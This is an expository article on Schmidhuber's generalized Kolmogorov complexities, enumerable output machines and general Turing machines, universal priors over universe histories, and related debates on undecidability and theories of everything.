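# Schmidhuber's generalized Kolmogorov complexities and algorithmic theories of everything

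## Background: universes as strings, programs as descriptions

An algorithmic theory of everything is a probability distribution, based on the theory of computation, over the possible histories of a universe. Physicists usually use "theory of everything" to mean a set of equations that covers all forces and particles, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the research institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, used it to mean such a distribution. The state of a universe at each tick of a discrete clock, starting from its big bang, can be written as a string of zeros and ones. Joining these strings gives one long, perhaps infinite, bitstring x that contains the universe's whole past and future. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber asked how probable each x is if both the history and its probability must have a finite description. An answer is a function P,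 and he counted each P as a separate theory of everything.

This picture excludes universes with truly continuous time, because their histories can't be written in this form. Schmidhuber thought that nothing in physics requires continuous time, and that even quantum randomness might come from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random. The mathematics does not depend on these conjectures about physics.

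Schmidhuber's 2000 report contains the whole theory. His message announcing it to a mailing list, *on formally describable universes and measures* (Schmidhuber, 2000), outlined two halves, one on the length of descriptions and the other on the time that computations take. He then published the halves separately. *Hierarchies of generalized Kolmogorov complexities and nonenumerable universal measures* (Schmidhuber, 2002) covers description length, and Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, cites it for generalized complexities and priors. *The Speed Prior*, a 2002 conference paper, covers computation time. Schmidhuber's later survey, *The New AI*, lists both papers.

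### The shortest program

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other, given the right program. The machines in this theory read their program one bit at a time, and the program consists of the bits they have read when they stop reading. Such programs are called self-delimiting because they need no end marker, and no program is the beginning of another.

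Any string can be made self-delimiting by adding a short header. Schmidhuber writes the string's length in binary with every bit doubled, then 01 as a divider, then the string itself. For example, 01101 has length five, which is 101 in binary, so its code is 110011, then 01, then 01101. The header's length is about twice the binary logarithm of the string's length. If programs are self-delimiting and fair coin flips supply their bits, a program p of l(p) bits comes up with probability 2^−l(p). Because no program is a prefix of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1.

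The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest halting program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop. A string recording a million fair coin flips, one bit per flip, almost certainly has a K of about a million.

Switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. This is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, there is a fixed program, a compiler, that lets the first run everything written for the second. Given the compiler followed by the second machine's shortest program for x, the first machine prints x. So K on the first machine exceeds K on the second by at most the compiler's length, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. The choice of machine therefore matters little for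 long strings, but it can matter a lot for short ones, and a compact set of physical laws may well be a short string.

A counting argument shows that most finite strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^c has a program that saves more than c bits. For example, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. Almost no infinite string has a finite program, because programs are countable and infinite strings are not.

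### Answers that arrive without notice

A quantity is recursive if some program computes it and halts. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, deciding whether a given program ever halts, has no recursive solution. A program that never halts can still solve it. It prints 0, simulates the given program, and replaces the 0 with a 1 if the given program halts. The printed answer changes at most once and is correct from some moment on, but the user never gets a signal that a 0 is final.

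A number is enumerable if a program can approach it from below without ever lowering its estimate. A wider class, the numbers computable in the limit, requires only that the estimates converge, even if there is no computable bound on how long that takes. K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, is computable in the limit but not enumerable. A program can approximate it from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length falls until it reaches K(x). If another program could approximate K(x) from below, a third could run both until their estimates met, then halt with the exact value. But K is not recursive, so this is impossible.

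The most famous enumerable number is Omega, which Gregory Chaitin introduced. It is the chance that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program:

Omega = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over all halting programs p.

We can approximate Omega from below by running every program in parallel and adding 2^−l(p) whenever a program p halts. Given the first n bits of Omega, we can continue until the total reaches the number those bits represent. Any program of n bits or fewer that has not halted by then never will, since its contribution would push the total past Omega. The first n bits therefore determine which programs of up to n bits halt. They contain so much information that no halting program much shorter than n bits can print them.

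### Solomonoff's prior

Schmidhuber's priors extend one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. Such a prior gives every finite binary string x a number μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. If sequences never stop, μ(x) equals μ(x0) + μ(x1), and μ is a measure. For a semimeasure, μ(x) only has to be at least that sum, and the total probability can be less than 1 but not more. The difference between μ(x) and the sum is the probability that the sequence ends at x. This can be positive when programs generate the sequences, because a program may print x and then run forever without printing another bit.

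Solomonoff's universal prior M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine, which can append to its output but never change it, produces output beginning with x when its input bits are coin flips. This is again a sum of 2^−l(p), this time over the programs that make the machine print x, each cut off at the last bit the machine had read when it finished x. Shorter programs contribute more. A ten-bit program adds about a thousandth, and a twenty-bit program adds about a millionth. M is enumerable but not recursive.

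The property that makes M useful is dominance. One prior dominates another if it is never smaller than a fixed positive fraction of it. M dominates every enumerable semimeasure μ:

M(x) ≥ c · 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), for every x,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ and c is a positive constant. Hutter explains this with a mixture. List all the enumerable semimeasures, give each a weight of 2^−K, and add them up. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so it dominates each of them. The hard part of the proof is to show that the sum is itself enumerable and agrees with M up to a constant factor.

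Solomonoff's convergence theorem turns dominance into a guarantee about prediction. Let the bits come from a computable measure μ that the predictor does not know. After each beginning x, the predictor gives the next bit a probability of M(x0)/M(x) of being 0, where the true probability is μ(x0)/μ(x). Square the difference, take its expected value under μ, and add up over all time steps, without end. The total is at most

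(ln 2)/2 · K(μ) + a constant.

The proof uses relative entropy, here the expected logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the next bit to M's. At every step, the squared error is at most half the relative entropy. Over n steps the ratios multiply, so the relative entropies add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the entire n-bit string. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^K(μ)/c for strings of any length. The sum is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant, and the total expected squared error is at most half of that.

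If the true law takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of predictions that miss by more than 0.1 is then below 35,000, even over an infinite future. Nobody can run this predictor, because no halting program computes M. The guarantee also covers only computable μ. Schmidhuber's larger priors, which are based on machines that may edit their output, are an attempt to get beyond that limit.

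### One short program for every universe

Schmidhuber had applied this idea to the whole universe before the report. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) imagined a "Great Programmer" who long ago wrote a program that runs all computable universes on one big computer. The program is easy to write. It takes all possible programs in order and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second step of those that remain, and so on. Program number k gets one step in 2^k, so a program that never halts cannot block the others, and every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed. Program 40 waits about a trillion steps between turns, but the inhabitants of its universe would not notice, because they measure time with clocks inside that universe.

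A program for a single universe is usually far longer than one that computes all universes. By the counting argument, almost every individual history is incompressible, so a program that prints it and nothing else must be about as long as the history. In a universe with simple laws and genuine noise, the laws fit into a few lines, but the program must specify the noise bit by bit. The Great Programmer avoids this by computing every possible noise sequence. With no addition to the program, this also gives Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, as a set of programs whose outputs agree for a while and later differ.

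The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar point in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, observing that a typical integer n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, whereas a trivial program prints all the integers.

A program that prints every universe, however short, describes ours only when combined with an address that picks out our universe among the outputs. For an incompressible history, that address is about as long as the history itself. The argument therefore gives people who like simple explanations a reason to accept the whole ensemble, but it does not help an observer predict what happens next. To make predictions, Schmidhuber needed a prior. In 1997 he used a version of Solomonoff's prior restricted to halting programs, and reasoned that our history could have been much noisier than it is, so the program behind it is probably short.

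### Which universe is this one?

The 2000 report makes the inference explicit. Let h(y) = 1 if history y contains a particular observer, and 0 if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this observer's universe is x, where h(x) = 1, is

P(y = x | h(y) = 1) = P(x) / Σ P(z), summed over all z with h(z) = 1.

A universe with h(x) = 1 certainly contains the observer, so its likelihood is 1. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the posterior probabilities of these universes are proportional to their priors. If exactly three universes contain the observer, with priors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, their posterior probabilities are one half, one quarter and one quarter. Similarly, given the history x so far, the probability of a continuation y is proportional to P(xy). The formula considers only whether a universe contains the observer, so a universe gets no extra weight for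 containing a thousand copies instead of one.

Everything now depends on P. The obvious neutral choice, giving every universe the same positive probability ε, fails if there are infinitely many universes, because any collection of more than 1/ε of them would have a total probability above 1. Tegmark, whose theory is that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, appears to make this choice. He wrote that "all mathematical structures are a priori given equal statistical weight". Schmidhuber replied that this is impossible because there are infinitely many mathematical structures.

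The uniform distribution over infinite bitstrings, which fair coin flips produce, gives each individual string probability zero. It is also useless for prediction, because after any history, however orderly, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who believed in this prior should expect the world to turn into noise at once. The 1997 paper reached much the same conclusion by observing that most continuations of a given history are unrelated to it, so in most universes there is nothing to learn from experience.

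Tegmark's full text is less vulnerable to Schmidhuber's objection than the sentence Schmidhuber picked out. That sentence advises physicists to vary the axioms of a model and see whether more generic structures would fit the observations equally well. Tegmark's formula for predictions places a uniform prior over "locations", each consisting of a structure, an observer in it and a moment in that observer's life. He warns that his summation signs do not imply a countable set. To predict perception X after perception Y, one adds up the locations where an observer has Y and then X, and normalizes. This is sound if there are finitely many locations. Tegmark also thought it possible that only finitely many perceptibly different structures have inhabitants, because small changes to our physical laws often seem to rule out observers.

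If he is right about that, equal weights for the inhabited structures are legitimate and Schmidhuber's objection does not apply to them. But he conjectured it from a survey of possible laws similar to ours, and a single structure with infinitely many observers would revive the objection, because proportions in an infinite set depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but only a third are if the same numbers are listed with two odd numbers for every even one. Tegmark's later survey, *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), calls the weighting problem "horrendous" for the ensemble of all mathematical structures, and mentions that the relative simplicity of our universe has led many people to suspect that the right weights involve complexity.

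Schmidhuber claimed the further advantage that programs form a definite list, each with a known length, whereas he found Tegmark's set of structures vaguely defined. He did not claim that his ensemble was strictly larger. In a sense the programs include Tegmark's mathematics, because a single program can print every theorem of every axiom system, but number theory can also encode every computation, so the mathematics can equally be said to include the programs.

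With infinitely many universes of positive probability, the prior has to be uneven, but this doesn't determine which universes it favours. P could still put nearly all its weight on one extremely long history of random bits. Schmidhuber excludes such a prior by requiring that P be computable in the limit, meaning that some program, given the beginning of a history, must produce estimates that converge to its probability. A program for the excluded prior would have to contain that whole random history.

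## Machines that revise their output, and three measures of complexity

A program whose estimates merely converge has to replace early estimates with better ones, which a monotone machine cannot do on its output tape. Schmidhuber therefore added two machines to the theory. All three machines can use their work tapes without restriction and differ only in what they may do to the output tape.

### Three rules for the output tape

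A monotone machine can only append bits. If its output has grown from 0 to 01 to 011, every later output begins with 011.

An enumerable output machine (EOM) can also edit its output, as long as the result comes later in alphabetical order. As in a dictionary, a string comes before its own extensions, and 0 comes before 1. For example, the output can go from 0 to 001, then to 01, then to 1. It can't go back from 1 to 01, because 1 comes after 01, just as "b" comes after "ab".

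A general Turing machine (GTM) can revise output it has already written. It can write 1, replace it with 01 and then restore the 1. It can also flip a single bit between 0 and 1 forever.

A program converges to a string x if, for every n, the first n bits of its output eventually match the first n bits of x and never change again. If x is finite, the output's length must also settle at the length of x. It need not be possible to tell when the output has settled. A string is describable if some finite GTM program converges to it, and enumerable if some finite EOM program does. A number between 0 and 1 is computable in the limit exactly when its binary digits are describable, so Schmidhuber applies the same standard to histories and their probabilities.

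Monotone machines and EOMs always converge. On an EOM, the first output bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Once it has settled, the same is true of the second bit, and so on. There are 2,047 strings of at most ten bits, counting the empty one, and the first ten bits of the output can only move forward through them in dictionary order, so they change at most 2,046 times. However, there is no computable limit on how long the last change may take. A GTM may never converge, as in the example of the endlessly flipping bit.

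### A universe with noise from the halting problem

Schmidhuber's example of a history that needs revision is a universe in which each state follows from the previous state and one bit of noise. The nth noise bit is 1 if the nth program in a list of all programs halts, and 0 if it does not. No halting program can compute the nth bit for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

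A GTM can nevertheless describe this universe. It starts with every noise bit at 0 and computes the history from those bits while running all the programs in parallel. When program n halts, the GTM changes noise bit n to 1 and recomputes every state after tick n. The state at tick 100 depends on 99 noise bits, each of which changes at most once, so the machine revises that state at most 99 times.

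The noise is uncomputable but far from random. Becher, Daicz and Chaitin, in *A Highly Random Number*, compress the same sequence. A halting program can print the first million bits from only the number one million and the number m of ones among those bits. It runs the first million programs until m of them have halted. The rest never halt, so their bits are zeros. Two numbers of about 20 binary digits each replace a million bits. The sequence is still uncomputable, because no halting program can find m for every length.

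An EOM can produce the noise bits, since they only change from 0 to 1. If we reverse the code, so that 1 means "never halts", the corrections go from 1 to 0 and an EOM can't make them. No other EOM program can produce the reversed sequence either. The original and reversed sequences add up to 1 when read as binary fractions, so if EOM programs could approach both from below, we could calculate each to any accuracy and determine which programs halt.

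### The convergence problem

A GTM can solve the halting problem in the limit. But Schmidhuber's Theorem 2.1 shows that no GTM can determine, even in the limit, whether an arbitrary GTM program converges. The proof adapts Turing's argument about halting, and Schmidhuber credits Hotz, Vierke and Schieffer with a similar proof for machines that compute with real numbers.

Suppose a GTM called U could determine whether any given machine converges on a given input. U would take the machine's number and the input, and its output would settle on 1 if the machine converges and on 0 if it does not. We could then build another GTM, T, that on input x runs U to check whether machine number x converges on input x. T keeps flipping its own output bit while U's current output is 1, and leaves the bit alone while U's output is 0.

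T has a number too, say t, so we can run T on input t. If U settles on 1, T flips its bit forever and doesn't converge, so U's answer is wrong. If U settles on 0, T's bit eventually stops changing, so T converges and U's answer is wrong again. Hence U cannot exist.

It follows that no procedure, even one with unlimited revisions, can sort the GTM programs into those that describe a universe and those that do not. Some easily defined universes also have no description, such as one whose nth noise bit records whether the nth GTM program converges.

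### Shortest descriptions

Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity K(x) counts only programs that halt. Schmidhuber's K^M(x), K^E(x) and K^G(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that converge to x on a universal monotone machine, EOM and GTM respectively. The invariance theorem holds for each of them. A monotone machine is in effect an EOM that only appends, and an EOM is a GTM that never moves backwards. Therefore, up to constants,

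K^G(x) ≤ K^E(x) ≤ K^M(x).

Both gaps can be arbitrarily large. For the gap between K^E and K^M, Schmidhuber uses Omega, the halting probability. An EOM program for Omega's first million bits consists of a fixed routine and the number one million, which has 20 binary digits and takes 32 bits in the self-delimiting code. The routine approximates Omega from below and keeps the first million bits of the current approximation on the output tape. Since the approximation never decreases, the output never changes to an alphabetically earlier string, and it settles on the correct bits. In general, an EOM needs on the order of log n bits of program to output the first n bits of Omega.

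A monotone machine can't use this routine, because it can't correct the first bit it prints. Suppose some other monotone program p converges to the million bits. A halting program that contains p and the number one million could run p until a million bits have appeared, then stop. But no halting program for these bits is much shorter than a million bits, so p must be at least a million bits long, minus 32 bits and a constant. Schmidhuber gives the length as n bits up to a constant, which is slightly stronger than this argument, from Becher and colleagues, proves, but either version makes the gap unbounded.

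A monotone machine could print all the estimates of the million bits of Omega one after another, ending with the correct ones. That program is short, but its output converges to the whole sequence of estimates rather than to the correct bits alone. Becher and colleagues used such sequences to separate K^M from K. For estimates of n bits, the monotone program needs on the order of log n bits. A halting program that printed the same sequence would need nearly n bits, because the last estimate is the first n bits of Omega.

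### Which of these lengths can be found in the limit

K^E is computable in the limit. A program can run all EOM programs in parallel and keep a list of those whose current output is x. Once an output moves past x, it can never return, so each program enters and leaves the list at most once. The length of the shortest program on the list eventually settles at K^E(x).

On a GTM, an output can leave x and return any number of times, so this method fails for K^G. Theorem 3.1 proves that every other method fails too. If a GTM could compute K^G in the limit, another GTM could take a number m, estimate K^G for every whole number up to 2^(2^m), and display the number with the highest estimate. It would correct its output whenever the estimates changed, and since there are finitely many estimates and each one settles, the output would settle too. By the counting argument, the number it settles on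 has a K^G of at least about 2^m bits, which is more than a million bits for m = 20. But the procedure describes the same number with a fixed routine and an encoding of m, which takes 13 bits for m = 20. However long the fixed routine is, a large enough m makes this description shorter than the number's K^G, which is a contradiction because K^G is the length of the shortest description.

The contradiction disappears if we replace K^G with K^E, because K^E is computable in the limit. The procedure then exists, and it finds numbers that a GTM can describe briefly but no EOM can compress. Schmidhuber uses this shortcut to prove that the gap between K and K^G is unbounded. For the gap between K^E and K^G, he constructs the strings explicitly in Theorem 3.3.

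Let Ξ be the probability that a universal EOM fed coin flips produces an output above a fixed simple string x. Strings are read as binary fractions, so 01 means one quarter. Like Omega, Ξ is enumerable, because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−l(q) to a running total whenever an output first rises above x, where q is the part of the program read so far. An EOM's output never decreases, so we never have to subtract anything.

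Suppose we have the first n bits of Ξ. As with Omega, we can keep running programs until no program shorter than n bits can still output a value above x for the first time. Let y be the lowest output above x so far, and let z be the shortest string that represents the point halfway between x and y. No program shorter than n bits can converge to z. If its output has not yet risen above x, it never will. If it has, the output is already at least y and cannot decrease. So K^E(z) is at least n, up to a constant.

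For example, suppose x is 0 and the outputs above it so far are 1, 011 and 0101. The lowest is 0101, or 5/16, so z is 00101, or 5/32.

A GTM can find z without any bits of Ξ as input. It approximates the first n bits of Ξ from below and recalculates z as they change. If another program's output now jumps from 0 to 001, which is 1/8, y falls to 001 and z falls from 00101 to 0001. An EOM cannot make this correction because its output can never decrease. The GTM needs only x, n and a fixed routine, so K^G(z) is on the order of log n. When n is one million, an EOM needs about a million bits for z, while a GTM needs the 32 bits for n, a few for x, and the routine.

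The choice of machine therefore affects which universes count as simple. A universe whose noise consisted of a million bits of Omega would have a short description on an EOM but not on a monotone machine. If its noise were a suitable z instead, only a GTM could describe it briefly.

### Earlier and parallel work

The idea of an answer that may change finitely often is much older than these machines. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965), Putnam studied procedures that print a series of yeses and nos, the last of which is always correct. In the same issue of the journal, E. Mark Gold studied problems that can be solved by guesses that eventually stop changing. Putnam proved that trial-and-error procedures decide exactly the questions that a halting program could decide with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that says whether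 any given program halts. If the number of corrections has a fixed limit for all inputs, the procedures decide fewer questions, namely membership in combinations, by "and", "or" and "not", of sets whose members a program can list.

Schubert's *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974) applied limit computation to the search for shortest programs. Schmidhuber also compares GTMs with Mark Burgin's inductive Turing machines, which can likewise produce results without halting.

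Putnam's theorem suggests that K^G is close to Kolmogorov complexity with a halting oracle, and Chernov and Schmidhuber proved in *Prefix-like Complexities and Computability in the Limit* that the two differ by at most a logarithmic term. In *Limit complexities revisited*, Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues give a simple proof of a theorem by Nikolay Vereshchagin that explains what the oracle contributes. Let C(x|n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the number n, where programs need not be self-delimiting. C(x|n) may fluctuate as n grows, but the highest value it keeps returning to equals the complexity of x with a halting oracle, up to a constant.

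A large n can replace the oracle because it works as a time limit. The program runs other programs for n steps and treats those still running as if they never halt. An oracle computation queries the oracle about only finitely many programs, so all the answers obtained this way are correct once n is large enough.

The other half of the proof shows that the oracle does at least as well as a large n. For each n, the list of strings with C(x|n) below k has fewer than 2^k members. The proof needs a k-bit oracle code for every string whose C(x|n) stays below k for all large n. The oracle procedure goes through all pairs of a string and a starting point N. It adds the string to the lists for every n from N onwards if no list then exceeds 2^k members, which the oracle can check. A string already on all these lists doesn't make them longer, so the procedure always accepts it. The procedure accepts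 at most 2^k strings, which is few enough for k-bit codes. Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same result for self-delimiting programs.

Omega is random only for machines without an oracle. Becher and Chaitin (2002) point out in *Another Example of Higher Order Randomness* that, with a halting oracle, its first n bits can be described in at most 2 log n bits plus a constant. Becher, Daicz and Chaitin had already found a number that remains random even with the oracle. It is the probability that a never-halting monotone machine, fed coin flips, prints only finitely many symbols. Becher and Chaitin went one level higher by treating the output as a list of whole numbers and taking the probability that it omits only finitely many of them. Even a GTM cannot compress the beginnings of these two numbers by more than a constant, so they are more random than Schmidhuber's strings z, which a GTM compresses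 easily.

### The argument from undecidability

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argue that no algorithm can yield a complete theory of the universe. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with mechanical rules of inference and axioms that a program can list. They require the system to be consistent and able to express arithmetic, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, and some true statements in its language can't be proved within it. They conclude that a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic "truth predicate" to certify these truths, and that the universe therefore can't be a computer simulation.

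One of their supporting steps is wrong as stated. They credit Chaitin with showing that a formal system cannot decide any sentence whose own Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain bound. But if s is a long incompressible string, the sentence "s = s" is about as complex as s and is trivial to prove. Chaitin's theorem is about proving that particular strings have high complexity. The argument doesn't depend on this step, since Gödel's theorem already shows that there are unprovable truths.

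Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that limits on proof are not limits on computation. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple fixed rules, no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilize, but anyone can still compute the next state. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if the universe had to answer an undecidable question to reach its next state. Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, had made the related point on a mailing list that physicists want to predict individual events, whereas Gödel's theorem concerns statements with quantifiers, such as "for all n".

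Neither reply covers the universe with halting-problem noise. Each noise bit is an individual event, and computing the bits means solving the halting problem. A formal system that proves only truths can't prove the value of every bit, because a program could then compute any bit by searching the proofs. In such a universe, Faizal and colleagues would be right that every list of axioms misses some physical facts, but wrong that only something non-algorithmic could account for those facts, since a finite GTM program determines every bit. However, any simulation that produced all of this universe's states would have to revise some of them.

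If the truth predicate certified every truth of arithmetic, it would also solve the convergence problem, and a universe whose noise recorded its outputs would not be describable. Evidence of such noise would refute Schmidhuber's assumption that our universe has a finite description, but Faizal and colleagues offer none. They cite theorems such as the undecidability of the spectral gap, which concerns whether a quantum system needs some minimum energy to leave its lowest state. The theorem rules out a program that answers correctly for every system in an infinite family, but for any single system, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. The theorem's proof also relies on the halting problem, which a GTM can solve in the limit.

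The published debate has not addressed limit computation. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, welcomed the argument but asked for a clear statement that the non-algorithmic element belongs to nature and not to human minds. In their *Reply*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed and repeated that no purely algorithmic theory can be both consistent and complete for all physically meaningful questions. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), a critical essay from Against Professional Philosophy, accepts that the undecidability results are deep but describes "non-algorithmic understanding" as closer to theology or poetry than to physics.

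## Priors built on the three machines

Schmidhuber turns each of the three machines into a prior over histories as Solomonoff did with the monotone machine, by feeding its universal version coin flips. The probability of a finite or infinite string x is then

P(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over all programs p that converge to x.

This probability is P^M(x) on a monotone machine, P^E(x) on an EOM and P^G(x) on a GTM.

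Some programs never stop reading, such as one that copies each input bit to the output forever. If its instructions take 30 bits, it comes up about once in a billion trials and then prints an endless sequence of coin flips. Each particular sequence has probability zero, but together the sequences have a total probability of 2^−30. If we include such collections in the sum, P^M and P^E each add up to exactly 1, because monotone machines and EOMs always converge and so produce some output for every sequence of flips.

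P^G adds up to less than 1. A GTM program that flips an output bit forever converges to nothing, so no history receives its probability. Dividing P^G by the probability that the machine converges would correct the sum, but no GTM can compute that probability in the limit for every machine it is given, essentially because none can tell in the limit which programs converge.

To predict, we need the probability that a history begins with x, which Schmidhuber writes as μ^M(x), μ^E(x) or μ^G(x), depending on the machine. μ^M is Solomonoff's M. The probability that the history ends at x is P(x) = μ(x) − μ(x0) − μ(x1).

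### Probabilities as differences

M is enumerable because a monotone machine never changes what it has already written, so an output that begins with 01 will always begin with 01. On an EOM, such an output may later change to 1, so an estimate of μ^E(01) may have to fall. But the output never moves back in alphabetical order, so the total probability of 01 and everything after it in that order is enumerable, even if the probability of 01 alone is not.

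Schmidhuber bases a new class of priors on this. Let Cμ(x) be the total probability of x and all alphabetically later strings. If Cμ(x) is enumerable for every x, then μ is a cumulatively enumerable measure, or CEM. (Despite the name, a CEM may be only a semimeasure.)

Suppose a history begins with 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, and ends after a single bit with probability 0.05 if that bit is 0 and 0.1 if it is 1. Then Cμ(01) is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.65. Without the strings that begin with 01, this leaves Cμ(1) = 0.45. So

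μ(01) = Cμ(01) − Cμ(1) = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.2.

A program can approach both totals from below, but the difference between the two rising estimates may rise or fall. If the current estimates are 0.60 and 0.35, their difference of 0.25 is too high if the second estimate has further to rise than the first. Every CEM is therefore computable in the limit, but its estimates are not reliable lower bounds.

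### The universal CEM

Theorem 4.1 states that one CEM dominates all the others. The proof first lists all CEMs by going through all EOM programs and treating the output of each as a candidate for Cμ. At stage n, it examines the strings of up to n bits, from the alphabetically last to the first, and waits until the candidate's value for each string is at least as large as its value for the next one. Values that pass this test define a semimeasure. If a candidate never passes, the procedure waits forever and keeps the values from the previous stage, which also form a CEM. The list therefore contains every CEM and nothing else.

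The second step is to mix them, giving the nth CEM on the list a weight of 1/(n(n+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The mixture's cumulative totals are the weighted sums of its members' totals, so they are enumerable and the mixture is itself a CEM. Like the mixture behind M, it dominates each of its members.

The universal CEM agrees with μ^E up to a constant factor. It dominates μ^E because μ^E is itself a CEM. To prove the converse, Schmidhuber builds an EOM that samples from the universal CEM. The machine gives each string an interval on the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the current estimate of the probability that the output is exactly that string. The intervals are in alphabetical order and packed against the right end. The machine reads coin flips forever as the binary digits of a point on this line, and outputs the string whose interval contains the point. New digits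 can only move the point right, and the boundaries between intervals only move left because the cumulative totals, summed from the right, only grow. The point can therefore pass only into intervals of later strings, as an EOM requires.

The larger class adds, for example, a prior that puts all its probability on the binary digits of Omega, the halting probability. Its cumulative total for x is 1 if Omega is greater than x, read as a binary fraction, and 0 otherwise. A program can start with 0, approximate Omega from below, and switch to 1 if the approximation passes x, so this prior is a CEM and appears on the list. If it were number 31 (its actual position is surely far later), its weight would be 1/992, and the universal CEM would give every beginning of Omega, however long, a probability of at least 1/992. That probability is the product of the probabilities given to the successive bits,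 so at most nine of Omega's infinitely many bits could get a probability of one half or less.

M gives the first n bits of Omega the same probability as fair coin flips do, up to a constant factor. Omega is random in Martin-Löf's sense, which means that it passes every effective test of randomness. Hutter explains that, for fair coin flips, this is equivalent to M giving the first n bits a probability of at most a constant times 2^−n. M also dominates the coin-flip measure, so it gives them at least some smaller positive constant times 2^−n.

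Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on dominance, and Hutter notes that the theorem also holds for any weighted mixture of priors. The universal CEM's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities whenever the true measure is a CEM, and some CEMs cannot be computed by any halting program.

The drawback is that the universal CEM is only computable in the limit, whereas M is enumerable. This matters less for prediction, because a prediction from M is a ratio, M(x0)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall, as estimates of the universal CEM can. Given a program for an infinite history x, no GTM can in general find P^M(x) or P^E(x) in the limit, because it would have to determine which other programs produce exactly x.

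### No limit-computable prior is the largest

No limit-computable prior dominates all limit-computable priors (Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.2). Schmidhuber credits the proof to Hutter, who later gave a simpler version that starts with priors that a halting program can compute.

Let P be such a prior over the whole numbers. Divide the numbers into blocks, with 2^(n−1) numbers in the nth block. In each block, find the number to which P gives the least probability. That probability is at most the block's average, so it is at most 1/2^(n−1). Define another prior Q that gives this number probability 1/(n(n+1)) and the rest of the block zero. In the 20th block, P gives the chosen number at most 1/524,288, while Q gives it 1/420, which is more than 1,200 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate Q, even though Q is as easy to compute as P.

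The proof still works if every program can consult a halting oracle. A function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any desired accuracy, so for every limit-computable P there is a limit-computable Q that P does not dominate.

For histories, Q can put all its probability on a single sequence. At each step, the sequence continues with a bit to which P assigns a probability of about one half or less, so P assigns the first n bits a probability of at most roughly 2^−n. For every limit-computable prior, there is thus a describable universe on which its predictions never become accurate, just as M's predictions never become accurate on Omega.

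There is no largest class of priors that a limit-computable prior can dominate. For any limit-computable prior P, there is another, Q, that P doesn't dominate. Their average is also limit-computable, and it dominates Q as well as everything that P dominates. This process can be repeated indefinitely, starting from the universal CEM or any other limit-computable prior, but the universal CEM is distinctive because it belongs to the class it dominates. Schmidhuber raised a similar question about machines. He described one that always converges and can produce some outputs that no EOM can, and he doubted that there is a most powerful machine of this kind.

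In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) classified priors by their computability and by which other priors they dominate. He published the proofs in 2005. A prior can be recursive, estimable (a halting program can compute it to any desired accuracy), enumerable or limit-computable, and it can be a measure or a semimeasure. An enumerable measure is also estimable, because a lower bound on the probabilities of all other strings of the same length gives an upper bound on the probability of x. The eight combinations therefore reduce to seven classes, which give 49 questions of the form "does some member of this class dominate every member of that one?" The answer is yes in 15 cases and no in 34. Recursive and estimable priors dominate none of the seven classes, and no prior in any of them dominates all limit-computable measures. The 15 positive answers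 all follow from the existence of M and its normalized version. CEMs are not one of the seven classes, but Hutter mentions them as a natural class larger than the enumerable semimeasures.

We can avoid the non-existence theorem by giving up computability in the limit. Chernov and Schmidhuber proved that, on finite strings, P^G equals, up to a constant factor, the largest prior that is enumerable with a halting oracle. It therefore dominates every limit-computable prior on finite strings, and by Hutter's theorem it can't be limit-computable itself. Schmidhuber says that anyone who thinks indescribable measures do not exist may discard P^G.

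### Probability and description length

Leonid Levin's coding theorem states that the probability of coin flips producing a halting program for x is at most a constant times 2^−K(x), which is the probability of producing the shortest one. Each longer program for x is less likely, and the theorem limits how much their probabilities can add up to, so the shortest program alone accounts for at least a fixed share of the total.

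Theorem 5.3 is a slightly weaker result for EOMs:

2^−K^E(x) ≤ P^E(x) ≤ c · K^E(x)² · 2^−K^E(x).

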